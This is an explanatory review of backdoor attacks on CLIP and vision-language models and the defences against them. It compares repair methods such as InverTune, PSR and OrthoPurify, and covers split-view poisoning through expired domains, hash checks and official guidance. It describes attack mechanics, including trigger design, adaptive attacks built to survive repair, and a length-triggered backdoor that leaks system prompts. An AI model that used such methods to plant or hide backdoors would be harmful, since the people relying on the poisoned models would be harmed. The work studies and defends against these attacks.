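Before repair, nearly all of these attacks had success rates above 85%. Both methods lowered clean accuracy by about four or five points, to between 53% and 56%. PAR did better in every row, but part of its lead comes from a learning-rate schedule that starts high. With CleanCLIP's schedule, PAR reduced the striped patch's success rate on the ResNet-50 only to 51.5%, instead of 42.4%.

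A backdoor with a low success rate in classification can still work in retrieval. After PAR, the faint triangles worked in only 15.9% of classifications on the ViT-B/32, but they worked 91.5% of the time in a retrieval test that counted any target caption among the top five results as a success.

Defenders without 250,000 trustworthy image-caption pairs can use computer-generated images and captions instead. Against the striped patch on the ViT-B/32, 500,000 synthetic pairs lowered the attack's success rate to 3.7%, much further than the real pairs did, but clean accuracy fell to 48.0%. A stronger repair usually lowers accuracy, so this result doesn't show that synthetic data is better in itself.

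### Reconstructing the trigger

A defender who knew the trigger could repair the model much more easily, because training could include triggered pictures with correct captions. InverTune, a repair method by Sun and colleagues, tries to recover a working substitute for the trigger from the poisoned model.

The defender first finds the attacker's target by computing a universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern that makes the model misclassify almost any picture it is added to. In a clean model the resulting errors spread over many categories, but in a poisoned model they tend to go to the attacker's target. In one test where the target was mushroom, the share of pictures classified as mushrooms rose by 97.23 percentage points, while the next largest increase, for agaric, was 2.13 points.

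InverTune then searches for a pattern that makes pictures match the target's caption while changing them as little as possible. This pattern doesn't have to look like the real trigger. For BadCLIP, the reconstructed pattern worked on 89.72% of pictures and the original on 98.36%.

In the final step, InverTune compares the network's activity with and without the reconstructed trigger and selects the neurons whose activity changes most. It trains only those neurons to respond the same way whether or not the trigger is present, while a second loss term keeps the similarities between pictures and captions close to their old values. This step uses a single batch of 64 clean pictures, although the whole procedure uses 50,000 ImageNet pictures.

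Sun and colleagues tested six attacks on a ResNet-50. Repair reduced the attacks' success rates from between 80% and 98% to at most 1.02%, and clean accuracy afterward was between 53.5% and 56.1%. They report an average reduction of 97.87% in the abstract, but that figure is for BadCLIP alone. The average over all six attacks was 89.88 percentage points, which is lower mostly because some attacks had lower success rates before repair.

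They also offer a proof that the universal perturbation is functionally equivalent to the trigger. The proof assumes that moving a picture towards the target is the most efficient way to get it misclassified, which is close to assuming the conclusion. One of their tests is also evidence against full equivalence, because BadCLIP kept a success rate of 54.33% when they used the perturbation in place of the reconstructed trigger in the final step.

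InverTune depends heavily on finding the right target. Sun and colleagues tested this by deliberately giving it wrong targets for the mushroom backdoor. The attack's success rate still fell to 0.97% with "agaric", a kind of mushroom, but it stayed at 49.38% with "maillot" and 78.88% with "bee". InverTune's possible targets are the 1,000 ImageNet categories. Sun and colleagues argue that these are broad enough to include something close to any target, which is plausible for animals and household objects but less so for a brand or a person's name.

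### BadCLIP and BadCLIP++

BadCLIP is the best attack for comparing these methods because it survives ordinary fine-tuning so well. Sun and colleagues repaired four models backdoored with BadCLIP, which had different image encoders. Their comparison includes CleanerCLIP, a 2024 successor to CleanCLIP that makes finer changes to the meaning of captions.

| Repair | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 |
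|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.36% | 83.17% | 99.90% | 99.23% |
| CleanCLIP | 75.17% | 42.53% | 80.33% | 79.36% |
| CleanerCLIP | 21.16% | 3.25% | 31.17% | 64.60% |
| PAR | 17.78% | 1.17% | 18.14% | 76.37% |
| InverTune | 0.49% | 1.00% | 0.09% | 0.17% |

InverTune was the only method that worked on all four. Clean accuracy on the ResNet-50 fell from 58.32% before repair to 55.25% after InverTune and 50.95% after PAR.

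The results of such comparisons depend heavily on who runs them. On the ViT-B/32, Sun and colleagues found that BadCLIP still had a 76.37% success rate after PAR, whereas PAR's developers reported 18.2%. The two groups used different target words and tuned the triggers separately. For CleanCLIP on the ResNet-50, BadCLIP's developers reported a remaining success rate of 89.6%, but Singh and colleagues got 40.1% after adjusting the training settings, with almost the same clean accuracy. Developers can make a rival repair method look weak by leaving it at poor settings, and even a fair tester may not search long enough to find good ones.

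The same caution applies to BadCLIP++. Liang and colleagues report that it still succeeded 99.98% of the time after CleanCLIP and 96.32% after CleanerCLIP. In their tests, CleanerCLIP reduced the older BadCLIP's success rate to 1.61%, so the newer attack is evidently much harder to remove. But their ordinary clean fine-tuning used a learning rate of 0.0000045, less than a quarter of the rate that Singh and colleagues chose for CleanCLIP. If they also ran CleanCLIP at a similarly low rate, the 99.98% result doesn't show how well BadCLIP++ would survive CleanCLIP at a higher one.

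They also tested defences that train on the poisoned data instead of repairing a finished model. SafeCLIP, introduced in *Better Safe than Sorry*, repeatedly sorts the training pairs into those that look safe and those that look poisoned. It reduced BadCLIP++'s success rate to 0.37%, but the model's clean accuracy was only 15.21%. SafeCLIP was made for training from scratch, and even undefended models trained from scratch on 3 million pairs reach only about 19%, so the small dataset may explain the low accuracy as much as the defence does. Singh and colleagues tried to adapt SafeCLIP to fine-tuning an existing model and got 39% clean accuracy, with a 41% attack success rate for faint stripes.

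The abstract of *BadCLIP++* claims an attack success rate above 99.90% under nineteen defences, but the results for CleanerCLIP and SafeCLIP contradict this. The practical difference is small for CleanerCLIP, since an attack that works 96.32% of the time is still serious, and few users would accept a model with 15.21% accuracy. However, SafeCLIP's result shows that the poisoned data does not produce a backdoor under every training method.

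The PAR and InverTune papers don't include tests on BadCLIP++. BadCLIP++ might be harder to remove with InverTune than BadCLIP is, because the triggered pictures in BadCLIP++ lie so close to real pictures of the target. The neurons that respond to the trigger may therefore be ones the model needs to recognise bananas.

### Restoring part of the projector

Repair is easier if the defender has the original model. Someone who downloads a fine-tuned version of LLaVA can usually download the unmodified LLaVA too, and compare the two to see which parameters the fine-tuning changed. Restoring all of those parameters to their original values would remove the backdoor, but also everything the model learned about its new task.

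In *Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) restore only some of the projector's channels. Their method, Perturb-Select-Restore (PSR), covers attacks that train the projector and leave the image encoder and language model frozen. It builds on a comparison of LLaVA projectors, in which they slightly changed each projector's parameters in the way that most hurt performance on clean pictures. Performance fell more for projectors with a backdoor than for a clean one. The comparison used three attacks and 64 pictures per task.

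PSR uses the same sensitivity to choose what to restore. Each number that a projector layer outputs is called a channel and has its own row of parameters. PSR scales the channels up or down by at most 1.6%, in the most harmful combination it can find, and learns a score for each channel that is low if the channel is easily disturbed. It repeats this 1,000 times on 256 clean examples. Then, in each layer, it restores the original parameters of the 30% of channels with the lowest scores.

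The table shows the range of success rates across six attacks, all of which started above 90%. The captioning tests use COCO, and the question-answering tests use VQAv2, a standard set of questions about pictures.

| Repair | LLaVA-1.5, captions | LLaVA-1.5, questions | Qwen3-VL, captions | Qwen3-VL, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 30% of channels | 0.7–34.1% | 0.2–53.0% | 16.4–67.8% | 4.0–13.1% |
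| Channels with the largest parameters | 0.1–9.9% | 0–8.9% | 15.8–45.2% | 8.4–18.7% |
| PSR | 0–1.6% | 0.1–1.4% | 0–1.7% | 0–0.6% |

Restoring a random 30% of LLaVA's channels cut the plain patch's success rate in captioning from 99.38% to 0.66%. PSR's effect on that model therefore comes more from having the original parameters than from knowing which ones to restore. The choice matters more on Qwen3-VL, whose projector has several separate modules and where the backdoor was also spread across layers. Restoring channels in only the first group of layers left success rates above 82%, while restoring them in both groups brought the rates below 2%.

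PSR had little effect on ordinary performance in most cases. LLaVA's caption score, which measures agreement with captions written by people, was between 117.8 and 124.2 before repair and between 120.6 and 122.9 after. Restoring every channel of Qwen3-VL also removed the backdoor, but the model's caption score dropped to 68.8, compared with at least 123.0 after PSR. The worst case was the VLOOD attack on LLaVA, which had already reduced the model's accuracy on questions to 41.60%. PSR reduced it further, to 26.57%.

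### Removing directions from the update

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents OrthoPurify, which also needs the original parameters but edits combinations of parameters instead of whole channels. This paper shares two authors with the PSR paper and tests the same six attacks, so the two are not fully independent evidence.

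The update to a layer, ΔW, is its current parameters minus its original ones. Singular value decomposition breaks this matrix into directions and ranks them by how much of the change they account for. Yang and colleagues compared the main directions in poisoned and clean updates. Most were within 30 degrees of each other, but in every attack one direction of the poisoned update was more than 70 degrees from every direction in the clean one.

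Removing that direction from the update eliminated the backdoor. However, keeping only that direction produced a low success rate, so the backdoor evidently also relies on changes that serve the ordinary task.

A defender has no clean update to compare with, so OrthoPurify makes a rough one by training the original model for eight steps on 64 clean samples. Such a model is far from fully trained, but its main directions settle early. The method then removes every direction more than 50 degrees from the clean ones:

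$$
W_{repaired}=W_{poisoned}-\Delta W\,D\,D^{\top}
$$

The columns of D are the directions to remove. Suppose the poisoned update has two main directions, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the clean one has (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.17, 0.98). The first directions are the same and the second directions are 80 degrees apart, so D contains (0, 1, 0). Removing that direction changes a row of the update such as (0.5, 0.3, 0) to (0.5, 0, 0).

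In the main tests on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL, all six attacks had a 0% success rate in both captioning and question answering. Ordinary performance usually stayed about the same or improved. The largest drop in question-answering accuracy was from 70.18% to 61.39%, for VLOOD on LLaVA.

Unlike PSR, OrthoPurify has results for backdoors outside the projector. It removed a patch backdoor from a LLaVA model in which the attacker had trained all 7 billion parameters. Against BadVision, which places the backdoor in the image encoder, it lowered the attack's success rate from 96.88% to 6.84%. That is still above the 2.73% rate at which clean pictures produced the attacker's output, so a weak backdoor may have remained. OrthoPurify did little harm to models without a backdoor, so a user could run it as a precaution.

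Neither method helps if the backdoor was already in the model the defender treats as the original. For example, a new CLIP model trained on poisoned web data has no earlier clean version. CleanCLIP, PAR and InverTune can still be applied to such a model because they don't need a clean version.

### Hiding the trigger when the model answers

*PurMM*, by Jiang, Liang and colleagues, leaves the poisoned model unchanged and removes the trigger from the input. They found that a poisoned model's attention concentrates on the trigger, especially in the deeper layers of the language model. Earlier layers still spread their attention over the image, which may explain why the model works normally without a trigger.

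LLaVA-1.5 divides a picture into a 24 × 24 grid and represents each square by one token. The trigger in PurMM's tests is a small black square in the middle of the picture, which overlaps only four of the 576 grid squares. In each layer, PurMM groups the tokens by how much attention they receive and marks the group that receives the most. It then unmarks any token that is not next to one marked in the deeper half of the layers, since such tokens are more likely to be ordinary parts of the picture. Finally, it sets the remaining marked tokens to zero, and the model answers again.

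This method requires no clean data, no original model and no training, but the defender needs access to the model's internal attention. Like BYE, the data filter that uses attention, it assumes that the trigger is small and local.

In Yang and colleagues' tests, PurMM reduced the success rate of an ordinary patch attack to 0% but left TrojVLM, which also uses a small patch, at 50.0%. TrojVLM inserts the attacker's phrase into an otherwise accurate caption, so the model still has to use the rest of the picture. CleanSight, another method that works at this stage, left TrojVLM at 11.7%. Both methods add computation to every answer, while OrthoPurify repairs the model once. Yang and colleagues estimate that OrthoPurify takes less total computation than PurMM after 16 queries and less than CleanSight after 68.

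### Attacks designed against a particular repair

CleanCLIP looked reliable until other researchers chose triggers to defeat it. Changing the trigger from random noise to stripes was enough in many cases, and the attacker didn't need to control training. The newer methods therefore need to be tested against attackers who know how the repair works. The methods' developers have run some tests of this kind, but with varying rigour.

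PAR's test is the weakest. Singh and colleagues took a model that PAR had repaired, planted a backdoor in it again, and repaired it a second time to see whether PAR would push it back to its first poisoned state. PAR did not, but the attacker never tried to build a backdoor that survives PAR, such as one that persists when the image and text vectors rotate together.

Sun and colleagues tested InverTune against an attacker who simulates the reconstruction step and adjusts the trigger to resist it. The more aggressive of the attack's two versions partly worked, since the reconstructed trigger succeeded on only 63.51% of pictures. The final repair still reduced the real trigger's success rate to 0.01%. InverTune identified the target correctly against both versions. An attack aimed mainly at hiding the target would be a harder test, because mistakes in identifying the target left the backdoor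 most intact.

Yang and colleagues added a penalty to the attacker's training to keep the update close to the clean directions. A strong penalty stopped the backdoor from forming, while a weak one left a working backdoor. OrthoPurify removed that backdoor completely, but only after they lowered the angle for removing directions from 50 to 20 degrees. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect would have to use the lower angle from the start. Yang and colleagues recommend the lowest angle that preserves ordinary performance, which a defender can check on clean data.

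PSR was tested the most thoroughly. In the strongest test, Liu and colleagues had the attacker run the entire repair during training, so that the backdoor was trained to work with the suspicious channels restored. These backdoors succeeded at least 90% of the time before repair and at most 2.94% of the time after it. The tests cover four attacks on one model and one task, and the attacker could train only the projector. An attacker who controls training could avoid PSR more simply by putting the backdoor in the image encoder, which PSR never changes.

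## What filtering and fine-tuning can certify in a supply chain

A company that builds a product on someone else's vision-language model may rely on the supplier's statement that the training data passed a filter, or on having fine-tuned the model on its own data, without running any of these repairs. The value of either assurance depends on where the poison entered the supply chain and what people later in the chain could still inspect.

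### One picture's route into a product

Suppose someone posts a picture of a dog with a trigger patch on a website. The table shows the picture's path from there to a product that answers customers' questions about photographs.

| Stage | Who can alter it | What the next party receives | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | the site's owner, or anyone who buys the domain later | the picture and its text on the day a crawler visits | who made the picture, and any earlier version |
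| List of links | the dataset's maintainer | web addresses and captions, sometimes with scores or hashes | the file the maintainer saw |
| Downloaded dataset | the downloader, and whoever controls the linked sites that day | usually a trained encoder in place of the data | the individual pairs |
| Pretrained encoder | its trainer, or someone who alters and republishes it | a generative model with the encoder inside | how the encoder behaved before any further training |
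| Generative model | its developer | the model's parameters, or only access to its answers | often the exact encoder and datasets behind it |
| Fine-tuned product | the company that sells it | answers to questions | the parameters, and often the base model's name |

The most important loss of information happens when a dataset is used to train an encoder. The density detectors and TraceGuard look for groups of pairs that share a trigger, so they need the data. Someone with only the encoder has millions of parameters and no record of which pairs shaped them. They can still try to reconstruct a trigger with a method like InverTune, but that requires access to the model's internals, which a customer of the finished product doesn't have.

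Even when the training data is available, inspecting it by hand is slow. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a reviewer who looks at 10,000 randomly chosen pairs has a 37% chance of seeing no poisoned pair. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the reviewer would need to look at about 30,000 pairs, and would still have to recognise that the pair was poisoned.

### Pictures that change after the maintainer lists them

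Storing and redistributing billions of pictures is expensive and raises copyright and privacy problems, so many image datasets contain only captions and links. Each user downloads the pictures separately, sometimes years later. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) describe an attack on this arrangement that they call split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the later user see different files at the same address.

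The attacker buys an expired domain and serves new pictures from the old addresses. The captions are fixed in the published list, but the attacker can choose domains whose captions already suit the attack. The table shows how much of five datasets was on expired domains in 2022, and how much an attacker could have controlled for $1,000.

| Dataset | Listed pictures | On expired domains | Available for $1,000 |
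|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions (2018) | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| Conceptual 12M (2021) | 12 million | 1.19% | at least 0.12% |
| LAION-400M (2021) | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M (2022) | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-5B, English part (2022) | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |

At 2023 prices, an attacker could control 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M by buying domains for about $60 a year. In LAION-400M that is roughly 40,800 images, more than 100 times the 300 poisoned pairs used in the original attack on CLIP. If the number of poisoned pairs matters more than their share of the dataset, an attacker might need far fewer than 40,800. But the cheapest domains won't all have images with useful captions, which raises the cost of each image the attacker can use.

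To test the attack when the attacker can't change the captions, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a CLIP-type model on it. They tried to get one chosen picture misclassified and succeeded 60% of the time. In a second version, they tried to make an image generator's safety filter flag a harmless picture as unsafe and succeeded more than 90% of the time. Neither attack uses a trigger, and attacks on a single picture generally need fewer poisoned pairs than backdoors do. The experiment therefore confirms that an attacker who buys domains can influence a model trained at this scale, but it doesn't show how many pictures a backdoor would take.

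Split-view poisoning affects only people who download the pictures after the domain has changed hands. To find out how many do, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset, served no pictures from them and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. New datasets are also exposed. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and 0.1% of its pictures were already on expired domains the day it was released. An attacker could have bought those domains for less than $1,000.

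### What a hash proves

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing a single pixel gives a completely different code. Carlini and colleagues recommend SHA-256 hashes, and there is no known practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash. If the maintainer publishes a hash for each picture, the downloader can recompute the hashes and discard any file that doesn't match. The table applies this check to five cases.

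| What happened | Hash | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker replaced the picture after the maintainer recorded its hash | differs | poisoned picture discarded |
| The site's owner resized the picture | differs | harmless picture discarded |
| The attacker posted the poisoned picture before the crawler came | matches | poisoned picture kept |
| The maintainer computed the hash from a copy made after the replacement | matches | poisoned picture kept |
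| The attacker replaced the picture, but the downloader's software skips the check | not compared | poisoned picture kept |

A matching hash shows that the file hasn't changed since someone recorded the hash, but the file may already have been harmful then.

The fourth case could arise when a maintainer adds hashes to an older dataset. Carlini and colleagues did not have the original LAION-400M image files, only their CLIP vectors. They compared these with a download from April 2022, five months after the original version, and found that about 175 million images had changed. Hashes computed from that download would certify whatever images the URLs served in April 2022, including the changed ones.

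A related attack, frontrunning, targets datasets built by copying a website at predictable times. Someone who edits a Wikipedia article just before the copying program reaches it can get the edit into the permanent copy, even if volunteers undo it an hour later. Carlini and colleagues estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way. Their estimate ignores the blocks and rate limits that would probably stop anyone editing on that scale. Everyone who downloads the copy gets the same altered text, with a matching hash. The attack mainly affects text, though some image datasets link to pictures from Wikipedia.

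Before Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, none of the large image-caption datasets they studied had cryptographic hashes of its pictures. The maintainers then added them to six datasets: Conceptual Captions, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. COYO-700M has perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes such as resizing but can be fooled by an attacker. MMC4, RefinedWeb and OBELISC were released without any hashes in 2023, after the first version of the research was public.

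Hashes protect only users whose software checks them. Two older face datasets, FaceScrub and PubFig, already had hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the program behind about three quarters of the requests they logged, but users have to turn it on.

People who download an image dataset may have good reason not to reject every image that fails a hash check. Of the 3.3 million images in the original Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would discard 62% of the images still available, presumably almost all because of harmless changes such as resizing or recompression.

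Users also have to trust the maintainer, since a compromised one could give different lists to different people. Carlini and colleagues suggest publicly recording every list a maintainer releases, much as public logs record website security certificates. These records would expose inconsistent lists, but not a list that was poisoned from the start and given to everyone.

### The search for real cases

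There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker planting a backdoor through an image dataset. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs of split-view poisoning in two datasets by searching for domains that had changed owners and now served different images. In Conceptual Captions, they checked every domain with more than ten images and found one match, owned by a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. In LAION-400M, they examined a few thousand of the domains with altered images and found nothing malicious.

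This is weak evidence that nobody has tried. The search covered two datasets, ended in 2022 and could detect only attackers who had bought a domain. It would have missed someone who posted poisoned pictures on their own site before the crawl.

### "The data passed our filters"

This assurance applies only to the files the filter examined. LAION-5B's similarity scores, for example, describe the pictures as they were when the maintainers compiled the list. A developer who downloads the pictures a year later trains partly on different files, and has to check the hashes or rerun the filter for the assurance to hold.

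Passing a filter also means little unless the filter's detection rate for that kind of attack is known. A similarity filter that catches nearly all the poison in the plain patch attack misses most of it in BadCLIP++. Even with a better detector, the few poisoned pairs it misses can still sustain a backdoor. A dataset can also be unsafe without an attacker, as the repeated birthday-cake pictures in Conceptual Captions showed.

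A company may also have filtered only its own fine-tuning data. That reduces the risk of adding a new backdoor, but it has no effect on one that came with the encoder.

How many poisoned examples a filter can safely miss depends on how many an attacker needs. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) report in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that, for text models, this number hardly grows with the size of the training set. They trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using poisoned documents that taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Models of every size received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so larger models trained on more text. The researchers also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double that amount.

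The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack.

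The figure of 250 poisoned documents can't be assumed to apply to images. Those documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and a language model learns from predicting each token, so together they provided about 420,000 tokens of training material. A contrastive model learns from a poisoned pair only by comparing one picture and one caption with the rest of the batch. A trigger phrase is also identical every time, whereas the encoder's response to a patch can vary with the picture around it.

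The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs also depends on the type of trigger. In the *BackdoorVLM* tests, 200 were enough to plant a backdoor triggered by a rare word in the question, but not one triggered by a small patch in the picture. A model may also learn to produce gibberish more easily than to confuse one object with another.

CLIP showed a similar pattern on a smaller scale in Carlini and Terzis's experiments, where the number of poisoned pairs mattered more than their share of the training data. But LAION-400M is more than 100 times larger than the biggest dataset they tested, so the number needed to plant a backdoor at that scale remains uncertain.

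### "We fine-tuned on our own data"

Ordinary clean fine-tuning does not reliably remove backdoors from CLIP, even if the attacker controlled only the training data. A company that says it fine-tuned the model should therefore specify for how long, at what learning rate, and whether it froze the image encoder, since a frozen encoder keeps any backdoor it has.

Evidence from text models also suggests that fine-tuning can weaken a backdoor without removing it. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) used the length of the input as the trigger, so the text itself contains nothing suspicious. The attacker controls only part of the training data. In a classification test, 90 poisoned examples gave an average attack success rate of 91.43%.

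To test whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning, Wen and colleagues used programming tasks to plant one that made a model reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions from whoever runs it, when the input exceeded a certain length. They then fine-tuned the model to sort news articles by topic. The attack success rate fell to about 40%, from as high as 100% for inputs well above the threshold. The model sorted 91.55% of the articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for one that had never had the backdoor, so the backdoor could not be detected from the model's accuracy.

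Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* concludes that fine-tuning on a company's own data doesn't cleanse a model. The result supports this if cleansing means reliable removal, but it comes from a single test and doesn't establish a typical survival rate. It is also only loosely comparable to image backdoors, because clean photographs almost never contain an attacker's patch, whereas some ordinary news articles are long enough to meet the trigger condition. The clean data may therefore have taught the model to respond correctly to long inputs.

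Souly and colleagues also measured the effect of clean training, using a backdoor that made a text model switch from English to German. They planted it with different mixtures of clean and poisoned data, and each version worked almost every time at first. They then trained each version on clean data for at least 1,700 steps, and the success rates fell slowly, by amounts that varied between versions. The researchers didn't test whether the backdoors would survive the instruction and safety training that developers normally apply after pretraining.

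### A backdoor that waits for adaptation

A company might also scan a model for backdoors when downloading it. *BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack meant to pass such a scan because the backdoor becomes active only after the user adapts the model. It targets image classifiers adapted through visual prompt learning, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Instead, the user trains a pattern of pixels, such as a border, and adds it to every picture so that the model can do a new task.

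Before releasing the model, the attacker alternates between learning a border, as a future user might, and training the model to give the attacker's answer when both that border and the trigger are present. The backdoor still works when the user later learns a different border. On a ResNet-50 that a user had adapted to CIFAR-10's ten classes, the attack success rate was 98.66%, compared with 12.44% for a clean model.

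Yang and colleagues report that the trigger does nothing before adaptation. In their ImageNet test, the backdoored model chose the target class for 0.10% of triggered pictures, the same share as a clean model. The backdoored ResNet-50 classified 72.03% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly, but the test results imply that it classified 75.84% correctly when the trigger was added, exactly the clean model's result. Covering a corner of the picture shouldn't make a model more accurate, so the researchers may have used the clean model's results by mistake. The claim that the backdoor stays dormant needs an independent check.

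The detectors Neural Cleanse and ABS rated all six backdoored models they examined as clean. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* attributes such results to the backdoor being dormant during the scan. But Yang and colleagues say they ran the detectors on models that already had a learned border, so the backdoor should have been active, and the detectors must have missed it for some other reason.

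Yang and colleagues may also be too pessimistic about repair. A method called CLP removed the backdoor from a ResNet-18, but they count it as a failure because accuracy on the new task fell from 77.52% to 52.10%. A clean model adapted to the same task reaches only 54.10%. The attacker had already trained the backdoored model on similar pictures, so most of the accuracy lost to CLP seems to have come from that extra training.

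In *BadBone*, the user adapts the model without changing its parameters, so the paper doesn't test ordinary fine-tuning. The closest evidence comes from NAD, a repair method that fine-tunes a copy of the model on clean pictures and uses the copy to guide further training. After NAD, the attack on the ResNet-50 still worked 99.10% of the time.

The attack also has demanding conditions. The attacker must control training and know roughly what the model will be used for, and the user must follow the recommended way of matching old classes to new ones. The researchers left CLIP to future work, and according to Help Net Security, there is no record of the attack in deployed systems. Even so, a company that adapts a model has good reason to test both the model it downloaded and the adapted version it will use.

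### What official guidance asks for

The main US guidance on the subject is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the National Security Agency (NSA) published with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security* lists the three risks the guidance covers: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and data drift (changes in data over time). The guidance's ten steps begin with checking that sources are trustworthy and that data stays intact. CDO Magazine's *NSA Releases AI Data Security Guidelines for Defense and Critical Systems* (2025) highlights its advice to use digital signatures, track where data comes from and run systems on trusted infrastructure.

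None of this is compulsory. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) only encourages federal agencies, defence companies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the guide.

A digital signature shows who released a file and that nobody has changed it since. It would let users detect a public CLIP model that someone had altered and republished as the original. It wouldn't help against a publisher who planted a backdoor deliberately, or one who unknowingly trained on poisoned data and then signed the result. Provenance records, which show where data and models came from, can also help with repair after an attack. If they identify the exact base model, a defender can obtain the original parameters that PSR and OrthoPurify need.

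The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also offers voluntary advice. Its 2025 report on adversarial machine learning, AI 100-2, recommends that dataset publishers provide cryptographic hashes and that downloaders check them. It presents this as a basic defence against hijacked domains, which is the part of the problem hashes can solve.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act is binding only for systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, such as some used in hiring or medical devices. Once its rules apply, these systems will have to resist outsiders' attempts to change their behaviour. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to manipulation of training data or pretrained components. The article doesn't prescribe a particular filter, detection rate or amount of fine-tuning. But it explicitly covers pretrained components, so a provider that checked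 only its own fine-tuning data would address only one of the two routes by which a backdoor can enter.
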